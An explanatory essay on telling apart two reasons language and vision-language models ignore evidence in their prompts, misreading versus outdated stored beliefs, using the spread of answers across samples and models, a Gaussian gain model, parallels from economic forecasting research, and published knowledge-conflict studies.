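# Using disagreement across samples and model instances to diagnose why models ignore evidence

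## Two ways a model can fail to use evidence

A language model answers questions by predicting text, and it can draw an answer from its weights or its prompt. The weights are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts a very large body of text well, and facts that appear often in that text leave a trace in them. The prompt can include a document, a search result or, for a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), a picture. Because the world keeps changing after training stops at a certain date, the cutoff, developers use the prompt to keep models current. In retrieval-augmented generation, for instance, a search system fetches documents and places them next to the question. This approach assumes that the model will answer from the documents.

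A model sometimes fails to use evidence it has been given. Suppose a company's chief executive, Lind, stepped down last spring and Haddad took over. A user gives a model the press release announcing the change and asks who runs the company, and the model answers "Lind".

Suppose the press release reads "Haddad succeeds Lind, who led the company for nine years". The model could still answer "Lind" for either of two reasons. It may have failed to extract the right name, because a poor scan garbled "Haddad" or because it confused who succeeded whom, and so had no better answer than Lind. Or it may have understood the sentence, but the link between the company and Lind, learned from years of older articles, outweighed what the sentence said.

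The two failures need different repairs. For a misread page, the obvious things to try are a cleaner scan, larger type or a close-up. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) lists similar fixes that developers have tried on images, including cropping, zooming and better image encoders, and points out that they all assume the model cannot yet use the relevant visual evidence. These fixes do little when the model has already taken in the evidence. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested nine models on pictures that contradict what a model expects, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Sharpening the odd object or raising its contrast never raised the share of answers that followed the image by as much as one percentage point on any model, and cropping to the object lowered that share on seven of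 them.

When a model reads a page correctly but still answers from memory, the fix has to change how much weight the model gives to each. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked four open models who held various offices, without giving them any document. They selected the cases in which a model had stored both the old and the new office-holder but preferred the old one. Adding a date to the question ("As of 2024, who...") brought out the newer name in 61 to 81% of these cases. Adding a date would not help a model read an illegible scan. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) reports that her group compared a wide range of techniques for getting models to use context and found no clear winner. Mixed causes of failure would explain this result, though that is a guess.

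### The two causes

*Evidence* is the document, image or other input that supports an answer to the question. A *closed-book answer* is what the model gives without the evidence, and an *open-book answer* is what it gives with the evidence in its input. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) used closed-book questions such as "Who is the chief scientist of Google DeepMind" to find out what models had stored, and kept the wrong answers too, since those are also stored in the weights. The *prior* is the closed-book answer together with how strongly the model prefers it. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the evidence contradicts the closed-book answer.

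*Noisy perception* means that the model reads the evidence wrongly or unclearly, so the information it has to weigh is false or limited. The term covers text as well as images. A *stale prior* is an outdated belief, stored in the weights, that outweighs evidence the model has read correctly.

A clear natural example of a stale prior came in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 before its release. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had training data only through 2024 and at first no internet access. Karpathy showed it news articles and images from 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, its replies described them as fabricated. If the model had missed the dates, it would have had no reason to dismiss the articles as fakes.

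Most cases are less clear than that. Vision researchers usually attribute wrong answers to faulty perception, as *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) notes, but several groups now dispute this. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) directly compared that explanation with the alternative, that the model's prior overrides what it sees. They asked ten models for the colour of objects in pictures, such as a blue banana. Some answers were "yellow", but the models' internal states distinguished the blue banana from an ordinary one about as strongly when the answer was wrong as when it was right, which points to the prior. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) reached a similar result from behaviour alone. Five models that had answered every check question about the visual cues correctly still did worse on the final question when the wording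 strongly favoured a particular answer.

The two faults can also be hard to separate in text. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) collected questions that models got wrong closed-book and then answered the same way when given a real document containing the right answer. In one, the document says that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, and the model repeats its closed-book answer, Beyoncé. For one of the models, Llama2-7B, the old wrong answer appeared somewhere in the document in 32 to 88% of such failures, depending on the dataset, compared with 5 to 28% of all the conflict questions. When the team masked the old answer, the models repeated it less often but mostly failed to switch to the right one. Kortukov and colleagues suspect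 that limited reading ability partly explains the failures. The invented press release has the same problem, because it also names the old chief executive.

These two causes don't cover every failure. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes two mechanisms that earlier experiments found inside text models. Feed-forward modules can overwrite the context with stored knowledge, which is almost by definition a stale prior. Attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, can also fail to retain the context while the model writes. In that case the model took in the document but lost it before answering, which is noisy perception only in the loose sense that little evidence remained to weigh. A model can also go wrong without a strong prior. *Seeing is not Enough* tested models with questions about pictures in which several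 objects fitted the description. Models almost always committed to a single answer, and four of five still did so in 49 to 85% of cases when the instructions required them to list the candidates first.

### When ignoring the evidence is right

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) illustrates the dilemma with football. Argentina's men were world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before then should use a prompt that reports the result over what it learned in training. But a model that readily does this can also be misled by false text planted in the prompt, such as a forged press release.

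Models can accept the text they are given far too readily. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models passages containing a planted false answer. Of the 2,350 replies that attempted an answer, 59.6% repeated the planted one and only 4.3% gave the correct answer from memory; most of the rest were wrong in some other way. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports a milder form of this problem, in which models answer a question correctly from memory but get it wrong when retrieval adds text.

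Whether a model should rely on its input depends on the question as well as on whether the input is true. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) showed five models altered images and asked what is normally the case, which the models should have answered from memory. Accuracy fell from 86–96% when image and memory agreed to 18–56% when they conflicted, because the models reported what was in the picture. A photograph of a blue banana is evidence of that banana's color, but poor evidence of what color bananas usually are. An open-book answer that departs from the input is therefore a fault only if the input is true and bears on what the user asked. Both conditions hold in the running example.

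### Asking more than once

It is hard to tell from a single wrong answer why a model failed to use the evidence. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) uses a language model to sort errors into types, including "Parametric Overreliance", which means relying on internal knowledge over the source documents. The sorting model gets the question, the correct answer, the wrong answer and the retrieved passages. In the running example, it would get the press release and the answer "Lind", which are consistent with both faults. One way to get more information is to repeat the question and look at how much the answers differ.

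Answers differ at all because a model's direct output is a set of probabilities. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through its layers. In most vision-language models an image first goes through an image encoder, which turns it into lists of numbers that the rest of the network can process. The result is a score z(i) for every token i in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

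p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j.

T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when high and sharpens it when low. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and then the model computes the next distribution. If the model puts 0.7 on "Haddad" and 0.3 on "Lind", about three in ten answers will name Lind, the old chief executive.

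*Spread* is how much a set of answers differs. Variance measures it for numbers, such as the company's revenue, and entropy measures it for categories, such as names. Entropy is H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers that give each name. Ten answers split seven to three have an entropy of 0.61 (with natural logarithms), and ten identical answers have an entropy of zero, whether they are right or wrong. *Within-model spread* is spread across repeated samples from one model on one input. *Between-model spread* is spread across models trained with different seeds or in different ways, beyond the within-model spread of each.

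The meaning of a given amount of spread depends on which sources of randomness each repetition *redraws*, or allows to take a new value.

| Repetition | Redraws | Holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling again on the same prompt | The generated tokens, including any written reasoning | The weights and the encoding of the prompt |
| Rewording the document or re-rendering the image | The reading of the evidence | The weights, and the prior stored in them |
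| Training again with a new seed | The initial weights and the order of the training data | The training data, architecture and settings |
| Switching to a differently trained model | Possibly the training data, cutoff date and image encoder | Whatever the models happen to share |

Repeated sampling takes by far the least compute, and it also varies the least of the model's processing. A typical language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so nothing it writes afterwards can change its encoding of the press release. Serving software can therefore process the prompt once for many samples. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) describes a system that lets several samples share one stored copy of the processed prompt, and *FastDC* (2026), built for hallucination checks that rely on repeated samples, also reuses the prompt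 computation across them. If the model garbled Haddad's name when it encoded the prompt, every sample starts from that same garbled encoding. The samples can still disagree, because an unclear encoding may leave probability on several names. Reasoning also adds some variety, since one sample may copy out the sentence about the succession before answering while another goes straight to a name.

"The same encoding" is the same only up to small rounding differences. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial models give varying answers even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' prompts together, and the size of the batch affects how the arithmetic is carried out, which shifts the scores slightly. These shifts should not count as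 a fresh reading of the page.

To get a fresh reading, one has to change the input, for example by setting the press release in another typeface, reordering its sentences, or photographing it again. The change also has to reach the model. Vankadaru and DuTell found that three of their models shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels a side, which removes most of the blur or noise applied to the full-size image. Rewording the question is riskier than rewording the evidence. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried eight phrasings on three models and saw no change in 81.7% of samples, but Fouilhé and colleagues, comparing templates that included a plain question and a sentence opening "Of course", found that phrasing alone could move the rate of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points. A reworded question can thus change the weight of the prior as well as the reading, and the two effects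 are then hard to separate.

Retraining a model from a new seed changes the weights themselves. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs of small language models, with nine seeds at each of five sizes. The seed determines the initial weights and how the training text is divided into batches, while the corpus, code and settings stay the same. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used variants that change only the initial weights or only the data order, and found hints that data order matters somewhat more. Every run still learns from the same documents, so if the corpus ends before Haddad's appointment, no run will have learned of it.

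Only a model with different training data can change that, and models can differ in their training by a little or a lot. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compares DataDecide models trained on 25 different data recipes, with the same architecture and amount of training. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, sort groups of models by how closely related the members are, from models that differ only in seed, through small changes of recipe, to larger changes of data or architecture. Some pairs in that last group still share their early training, and shared training history reduces disagreement. Models can also share types of components. Vankadaru and DuTell list the same type of image encoder, CLIP ViT-L, for the vision-language models LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-1.5 and BakLLaVA. A detail that this encoder drops is likely to be missing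 from all three, so their agreement about the picture is weaker evidence than three independent readings would be.

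## What each cause predicts about the spread of answers

A misread page and an outdated belief can lead to the same wrong answer, but the answers may vary differently when something is redrawn. The predictions are easiest to work out when the answers are numbers. Suppose the press release also gives the company's revenue for last year as $50 million, but the model learned a figure of $40 million from older articles. With the release in its prompt, the model answers $41 million, which is a tenth of the way from its closed-book answer to the release's figure. This fraction is the *gain*, which is 0 when the evidence changes nothing and 1 when the model adopts the evidence completely.

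### Two faults with the same average answer

A short calculation with Gaussian distributions (bell curves) shows how either fault can produce a gain of 0.1. Before it gets the release, the model has a belief about the revenue whose centre is the closed-book answer, m, and whose variance is t². The smaller t is, the firmer the prior. The model then takes a reading, r, from the page. The reading equals the printed figure, x, plus an error that averages zero and has variance n², so a large n means noisy perception. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new information, weights the belief and the reading by their precision, which is one divided by the variance. The resulting estimate is

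m + G(r − m), where G = t²/(t² + n²).

The gain, G, depends only on the ratio of n to t. A baseline model with t = 1 and n = 1, in units of $10 million, has a gain of 0.5 and an average answer of $45 million. If the prior becomes three times as firm (t = 1/3), the gain falls to (1/9)/(1/9 + 1) = 0.1. If instead the reading becomes three times as noisy (n = 3), the gain falls to 1/(1 + 9), which is also 0.1. The average answer is $41 million in both cases, so we cannot tell from the average which fault the model has.

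| | Baseline | Firm prior | Noisy reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the prior, t | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Reading noise, n | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gain, G | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average answer | $45 million | $41 million | $41 million |
| Standard deviation of the estimates over fresh readings, Gn | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Variance of the belief after the evidence, divided by its variance before | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
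| Standard deviation of the belief after the evidence | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

Redrawing the reading does separate the two faults. Suppose someone photographs the release many times, each photograph produces a fresh error, and the prior stays the same. The readings then vary with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of n. Because the model moves only a fraction G of the way towards each reading, its estimates vary with a standard deviation of Gn, which is 0.1, or $1 million, for the firm prior and 0.3, or $3 million, for the noisy reading. The formula Gn holds even if the model doesn't use the gain that Bayes' rule recommends, because the error enters the answer in the same proportion as the rest of the reading.

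Psychologists have used variability in this way to study people. Karvelis, Seitz and colleagues (2018), in *Autistic traits, but not schizotypy, predict increased weighting of sensory information*, asked why expectations seem to influence perception less in autism. Either weaker expectations or sharper senses could explain this. They had 91 healthy volunteers judge which way a cloud of faint dots was moving. Two directions appeared more often than the others, and the volunteers came to expect them. Those with more autistic traits gave less variable answers and, though the evidence for this was weaker, answers less biased towards the expected directions. Weaker expectations should have made the answers more variable, so Karvelis and colleagues concluded that sharper senses explained the difference, and their fitted models supported this.

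Repeated samples from one photograph, however, all share the same reading, so at best they show how wide the model's belief is. Under Bayes' rule, the belief after the evidence has a variance of t²n²/(t² + n²), which equals (1 − G)t². Dividing by the prior variance, t², leaves 1 − G, or 0.9 for both faults. Comparing the variances of closed-book and open-book answers would therefore show the same 10% drop in both cases. No ratio of this kind can tell the two faults apart, because the noisy reading in the table is the firm prior with every distance multiplied by three.

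The absolute width of the belief does differ, at 0.32 for the firm prior and 0.95 for the noisy reading, compared with 0.71 for the baseline. But sampled answers reproduce that width only if the model's probabilities match its actual uncertainty, and the temperature setting also widens or narrows their spread. If temperature rescales the closed-book and open-book spreads by the same factor, it doesn't change their ratio, but we can't use that ratio to distinguish the faults. It does change the absolute width, which we could otherwise use.

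### Why a model that sees almost nothing looks stubborn

As reading noise increases, the spread first rises and then falls. The variance of the estimates over fresh readings, G²n², is zero for a perfect reader and peaks at t²/4 when n equals t. It then falls because the gain shrinks faster than the noise grows. With t = 1, the standard deviation Gn is 0.10 at n = 0.1, 0.50 at n = 1, 0.30 at n = 3 and 0.10 at n = 10.

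At n = 10 the model can barely read the figure. Its gain is about 0.01, so its answers centre on $40.1 million and vary by about $1 million, as little as those of the model with the firm prior. Someone who saw only the low spread would think this model had a firm prior too, but it has an ordinary prior and almost no evidence to weigh against that prior. An illegible scan may therefore make a model repeat its closed-book answer as consistently as a firm prior would.

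Low spread by itself is therefore ambiguous. Both faults in the table produce less spread than the baseline does. The inference that Karvelis and colleagues drew has the same limit, because in this simple Gaussian model sharper senses make estimates less variable only while n is smaller than t. Knowing the gain as well as the spread solves the problem in principle, because dividing the spread, Gn, by the gain, G, gives n. The result is 1 for the firm prior, 3 for the noisy reading and 10 for the nearly blind model. In practice, a gain near zero is hard to measure, and dividing by it magnifies any error.

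How well the Gaussian account describes language models has to be tested. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, fitted this kind of observer to nine models that estimated simple magnitudes, such as the position of a marker on a line or the ratio of two line lengths. Some models' answers leaned towards the middle of the range they had seen, much as people's do. The weight on the prior in the fitted equation is 1 − G. Blurring the images should raise this weight by making the reading noisier, and a longer history of earlier trials should raise it by making the prior firmer. The more accurate models generally shifted in the predicted direction more consistently.

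One exception was GPT-5 Mini, which estimated distances in a maze almost perfectly from a text description. Its estimates from a picture were less accurate, but when it got both, it gave the picture too much weight, so its gain on each source evidently didn't follow Bayes' rule. The priors in these tasks came largely from earlier trials in the prompt, so the results are only indirect evidence about beliefs stored in the models' weights. Ma and colleagues treat a prior weight above 0.9 as a sign that the model is essentially disregarding the stimulus. That corresponds to a gain below 0.1, which either a firm prior or a noisy reading could equally well produce.

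### Comparing models that start from different answers

Fresh photographs redraw the reading within one model. Another option is to give one page to many models whose closed-book answers differ. If model i has the closed-book answer mᵢ and makes the reading error eᵢ, its open-book answer is

yᵢ = (1 − G)mᵢ + Gx + Geᵢ.

This is the equation of a straight line with some scatter around it, so we can use regression to fit a line to the models' closed-book and open-book answers. The slope estimates 1 − G, and the residual variance (the variance of the points around the line) estimates G²n².

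With a gain of 0.1 and a printed figure of $50 million, a model that starts from $30 million should answer about $32 million, and one that starts from $40 million should answer about $41 million. The slope is 0.9 under either fault. The points lie within about $1 million of the line if the models have firm priors, and within about $3 million if they read noisily. Dividing the scatter by one minus the slope gives n, but when the slope is this close to one, a small error in it greatly changes the estimate. If the noisy models' true slope of 0.9 is measured as 0.95, the estimate of n doubles from 3 to 6.

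The line's intercept, its value where the closed-book answer would be zero, estimates Gx. Dividing it by the gain gives the average figure the models read off the page. Here the intercept should be $5 million, which gives $50 million after the division. If the result is $60 million, the models probably share a misreading, perhaps because a smudge makes a 5 look like a 6.

That example also shows why the test assumes independent reading errors. An error that all the models share shifts the whole line without adding to the scatter around it. Models with the same image encoder may make many such errors, and the residual variance would then understate how badly they read. The errors must also be unrelated to the closed-book answers, or they will change the line's slope.

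The test also assumes that every model has the same gain. If some models move further towards the printed figure than others, their answers scatter around the line even when all of them read the page perfectly, and this scatter could be mistaken for noisy perception. The extra variance equals the variance of the gains multiplied by the squared distance between the closed-book answer and the printed figure.

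A few samples give only a rough estimate of each model's closed-book answer, and errors in that estimate flatten the line, which makes the gain look larger than it is. Random variation in the open-book samples adds to the scatter. Taking more closed-book and open-book samples reduces both problems.

Economists run a similar regression on people in survey experiments. They ask participants what inflation they expect, tell some of them a fact such as the latest inflation rate, and ask again. Lecture slides on the website of a British economics society, MMF (2025), plot the second answer against the first and use the change in slope to measure how strongly the information affected the answers. Participants who get no information should have a slope of one, but their slope often differs somewhat because the two questions are worded differently. Closed-book and open-book prompts are also worded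 differently, so a comparison group of models with an irrelevant document in the prompt would be a useful check.

Such experiments usually attribute differences in gain to the prior. According to *Learning in Low- and High-Inflation Settings*, people who put a lot of weight on the information they receive probably hadn't been paying attention to inflation before. This inference is reasonable when everyone gets the same clear sentence, because the reading noise is then small and similar for everyone, but it would be a guess if they were given a scanned page or a photograph.

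The assumption of equal gain fits people less well. Eva, Lamla and Pfajfar (2025) gave households in the United States and Germany professional forecasts that varied in how precise they seemed. Greater precision mainly made households more likely to revise their expectations, and had less effect on the size of the revisions. Some people had a gain of zero, while others revised their expectations considerably. Economists have a theory for groups like this, and it makes its own prediction about disagreement.

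### Sticky and noisy information in economics

Average forecasts of inflation lag behind actual inflation, and economists have two main explanations. In *sticky-information* models, which Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis proposed in 2002, people check the news only occasionally. Those who have checked recently are fully up to date, and the rest keep their old forecasts. In *noisy-information* models, everyone follows the news continuously, but each person sees it with their own error and so adjusts their forecast only partly. The average forecast lags in both kinds of model, for much the same reason that both faults in the revenue example produce $41 million.

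Disagreement offered a way to choose between the competing explanations. Mankiw, Reis and Wolfers, in *Disagreement about Inflation Expectations*, assembled about 50 years of survey data and showed that people's inflation expectations differ a great deal. In December 2002, the middle half of economists expected inflation of 1.5 to 2.5% over the next year, while the middle half of the general public expected 0 to 5%. Disagreement also varied over time and was related to the level of inflation and how sharply it had changed. A simple sticky-information model broadly reproduced many of these patterns.

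To derive the sticky-information prediction, suppose all forecasters agree at first, and then a shock raises inflation by s. A share λ of them has not updated and still expects the old rate, while the rest expect the new one. The variance of the forecasts is then λ(1 − λ)s². If forecasters update once a year on average, three quarters of them are still out of date in the first quarter after the shock. A shock of two percentage points would then produce a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.75, or a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. Disagreement is largest when half have updated, and shrinks as the rest update.

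In the simplest noisy-information model, the shock does not affect disagreement. Each forecaster moves their forecast a fraction G of the way towards their own reading of inflation, so disagreement in one period equals (1 − G)² times the previous period's disagreement, plus G² times the variance of the reading errors. The size of the shock does not enter this sum because the shock shifts everyone's reading by the same amount, which moves the average forecast without changing the differences between forecasters.

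Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008), in *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, tested these predictions on three American surveys, one of consumers (Michigan) and two of professionals (the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip). They found that average forecasts lagged after shocks to monetary policy, technology and oil prices, with half of the error gone after six months to a year. But disagreement did not noticeably rise, and in five of the nine combinations of survey and shock they could reject the rise that sticky information predicts.

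Oil-price shocks were the exception, because they raised disagreement among consumers for a long time but did not raise it among professionals. The result for monetary shocks depended on the period covered. With data from the late 1970s onwards, they raised disagreement in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Another finding in the same paper favoured sticky information. Forecast errors shrank at similar rates after all three kinds of shock, whereas people who follow noisy news should learn faster about the shocks that matter most for inflation.

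Coibion and Gorodnichenko also note in a footnote that disagreement can rise under noisy information if the shock changes the amount of noise (heteroskedasticity). This caveat applies to language models too, because an unexpected name or an odd picture may be harder to read than a familiar one. The answers would then spread out even though every model had updated in the same way. *Disagreement about Inflation Expectations* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper with the same title as the study by Mankiw and colleagues, adds that disagreement can also rise if some people get more precise signals than others. More precise signals bring a higher gain, so this is another case of the unequal gains that upset the regression test.

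Later research has not settled the matter. Hur and Kim (2015), in *Information Rigidities in Survey Data*, objected that looking at one kind of shock at a time can mislead, because shocks often arrive together and partly cancel out. They instead measured all the news between surveys by the change in the average forecast. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, larger changes went with more disagreement in 21 of 24 combinations of economic variable and forecast horizon, as sticky information predicts. The pattern is strong, but turbulent periods could also produce it by bringing both large revisions and noisier signals. Hur and Kim allow that people may both update infrequently and see the news with noise.

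*How Do Agents Form Inflation Expectations?* (Wang, 2021) reached a similar result after adding a different kind of data, forecasters' own statements of how uncertain they were. The sticky-information model gave more stable and believable estimates than the noisy-information model, with about a third of people updating each quarter. The noisy-information model fit the data only with errors of three percentage points or more, at a time when headline inflation had a standard deviation of only 0.8. The estimates became more sensible when Wang allowed the volatility of inflation to change over time.

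Pure sticky information also conflicts with some of the evidence. Giacomini, Skreta and Turén (2018), in *Models, Inattention and Bayesian Updates*, studied about 75 professional forecasters who could revise their forecasts on Bloomberg terminals at any time. Only 40 to 50% did so in a typical month, which supports infrequent updating. But those who updated in the same month still disagreed, whereas sticky information implies that their forecasts should have been the same. The best explanation for the ordinary years combined infrequent updating with lasting differences in how forecasters model the economy, but it failed during the crisis of 2008 and 2009. *Fundamental Disagreement* likewise finds that the standard models match the disagreement in surveys only with additions, such as assuming that forecasters separate temporary changes from lasting ones.

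For diagnosing language models, the formulas matter more than the verdict on forecasters. They show that disagreement after news depends on whether everyone moves part of the way or some move all the way, though both can happen in the same group.

### When every instance holds the same old belief

In the sticky-information model, stale beliefs cause disagreement only when some members of the group have given them up and others have not. The formula λ(1 − λ)s² gives zero disagreement when λ is 0, because everyone has updated, and when λ is 1, because nobody has. When every instance of a model shares a stale prior, λ is 1, so all the instances answer "$40 million", or "Lind", and the spread is low. Such a prior is one cause of self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that the model repeats on every sample. The prior is also likely to survive retraining with a new seed.

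In *The Price Is Right*, a survey experiment by Armantier, Nelson and colleagues, consumers disagreed less after they were all given information about inflation. The Gaussian model can produce the same effect. If a group's closed-book answers have variance V, its open-book answers have variance (1 − G)²V + G²n², which is smaller than V when the information is clear and the group's closed-book answers were far apart. Models that start with different beliefs can therefore converge toward the page's answer even if none of them fully adopts it.

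The spread is high when some instances adopt the evidence and others ignore it. If one instance in ten answers $50 million and the other nine answer $40 million, the average is $41 million and the standard deviation is $3 million. The noisy reading in the table above has the same figures, but here every instance may have read the page perfectly. A plot of the answers would show two clumps instead of the single bell curve that noisy reading produces.

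Changing the printed figure would also show which cause is at work, just as economists use shocks of different sizes. If the release said $80 million, the gap between the old and new figures would grow from $10 million to $40 million. If one instance in ten still adopted the printed figure, the standard deviation would rise from $3 million to $12 million. Under noisy reading, it would stay at $3 million, provided that $80 million is no harder to read than the printed figure it replaced and the gain stays the same.

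With names, a model can't give an answer a tenth of the way from "Lind" to "Haddad", so a gain of 0.1 has to appear as one "Haddad" in ten answers. If only these two names occur, that share determines the entropy, so measuring entropy adds nothing. Wrong names other than "Lind" can add information. A model that misreads "Haddad" differently each time may answer "Hadley" for one photograph and "Maddox" for another, while one with a firm prior keeps answering "Lind". A model that can barely see the page will also fall back on "Lind", just as the nearly blind model fell back on $40 million.

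It also helps to keep each instance's answers separate. If ten instances each name Haddad in one answer out of ten, the pooled total is the same as if one instance always names Haddad and the other nine always name Lind. The disagreement is within-model spread in the first case and between-model spread in the second.

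## Finding out what the model says without the evidence

The gain measures movement away from the closed-book answer, so the first step in a diagnosis is to ask the question without the evidence. Suppose the model then names Lind as chief executive. If it also answers "Lind" when given the evidence, that answer may come from memory. If the closed-book answer is instead "I don't know", the model has no stale prior on this question, and an open-book error must have another source.

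Fouilhé and colleagues show how skipping this step can mislead. When a prompt named a false author for a book, the smaller of their 31 models almost never gave the true one. The GPT-2 models, and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, could not name any of the authors without the false statement either, so the prompt had no memory to override. If they had been tested only with the false statement, they would have seemed to have a strong tendency to follow the prompt.

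A single closed-book answer may also be a guess. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* checked for this by having the model write out the background behind its answer, then giving it that passage as evidence with the same question. On PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works, the eight models changed their answers in 2.3 to 16.6% of cases, even though the only evidence was their own text. The study dropped those questions, so its results describe only firm priors. In a diagnosis it is better to keep such cases and mark them, because a model that changes its answer after reading its own text is unlikely to have a prior that outweighs clear evidence.

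### Sorting the open-book answers into three bins

The next step is to ask again with the evidence and sort the answers. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage, replaced the answer in the passage with another name, and asked again. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. The model can answer "Germany" from memory, "Taiwan" from the passage, or something else. For the press release, the groups are "Lind", "Haddad" and neither.

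A stale prior pulls the model towards the answer it gave to the closed-book question, whereas a misreading can produce almost any name, such as that of a finance director quoted further down the page. An answer in the "neither" bin is therefore evidence against a stale prior. An answer in the memory bin is weaker evidence for one, because a misreading can also produce "Lind".

Some answers in the "neither" bin are not misreadings. Of the 40 such answers that Longpre and colleagues examined, 47.5% appeared nowhere in the passage, 17.5% were unrelated words copied from it, and 12.5% were correct answers that the scoring had not allowed for. A fifth belonged in one of the other bins and missed it only because the scoring required an exact match, as when a model answered "Amsterdam" instead of "New Amsterdam". Refusals and hedged replies also end up in this bin unless someone counts them separately.

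Many studies leave this bin out of their main figure. The *memorization ratio* that Longpre and colleagues introduced is

M = p(memory) / (p(memory) + p(evidence)),

where each p is the share of answers in that bin. Results from Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, show what this can hide. They gave six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, with documents whose answers were either correct or altered. The table covers the cases in which the closed-book answer was wrong and the document was right. The last column is calculated from the other three.

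| Model | Memory's answer | Document's answer | Neither | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.2% | 90.1% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.1% | 88.1% | 6.8% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 7.4% | 86.0% | 6.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 90.3% | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7% | 84.1% | 10.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3 | 4.1% | 79.3% | 16.6% | 4.9% |

GPT-4o and Llama-3 have almost the same memorization ratio, and they repeated their wrong closed-book answers equally often. But Llama-3 was three times as likely to give an answer that matched neither its closed-book answer nor the document. This suggests that Llama-3 reads documents less well, and that improving its reading would help more than weakening its prior.

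Numerical answers need a different rule. An answer of $41 million matches neither the remembered $40 million nor the printed $50 million, but a model with a firm prior could give it even after reading the page correctly. Only answers outside the range between the two figures clearly belong in the "neither" bin. For answers inside that range, the gain is more informative than the bin.

### Why reported rates of following documents differ

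Published studies disagree widely about how often models follow a document that contradicts them. Longpre and colleagues' main model, a version of T5 that they had trained on real search questions, rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. The results depended heavily on what the model had seen in training. In one comparison, the memorization ratio was 27.1% for test questions whose answers had appeared in the training set and 1.5% for the rest. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

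*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* reached nearly the opposite conclusion two years later and attributed the difference to the documents, because swapping one name leaves the rest of a passage pointing to the old answer. Given a sentence that made London the capital of the USA and also the home of the Washington Monument, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", as a careful human reader might. The researchers then had ChatGPT write fluent passages from scratch in support of the false answers. With two such passages in the prompt, the memorization ratio on PopQA was only 1.7 to 15.8%, depending on the model. They also checked by hand 50 of the answers that still followed the model's memory. Most involved common sense that is hard to override, or a passage that did not contradict the memory strongly and directly. Answers given despite such weak evidence reveal little about the prior.

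The format of that experiment also made a clean result more likely. Models could choose only the answer from memory, the answer in the passage or "Uncertain", so a model that misread the passage and arrived at some other name could not give that name.

Models keep their original answer more often when the prompt contains evidence for both answers, as it would if a search returned last year's articles about Lind along with the press release. With one passage on each side, the memorization ratio in the same study rose to between 43 and 65%. The order of the passages mattered greatly for some models. Llama2-7B kept its own answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 83% when that passage came second. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) likewise found that models leaned towards the original answer when only some of their passages had been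 altered, and that memorization remained at 2 to 15% even when all of them had been.

Irrelevant text can also change the rates. Fouilhé and colleagues put a paragraph about plant cells between a false statement about a capital city and the question. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the share of answers following the false statement rose from 29% to 93%. In some Ministral-3 models, it fell by up to 39 percentage points. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* found that a single irrelevant passage was enough to suppress remembered answers. On questions that had passed the check for firm priors, ChatGPT gave its remembered answer only 9.8% of the time and mostly chose "Uncertain", while Llama2-7B nearly always gave an irrelevant answer. A change between the closed-book and open-book answers may therefore have little to do with the evidence.

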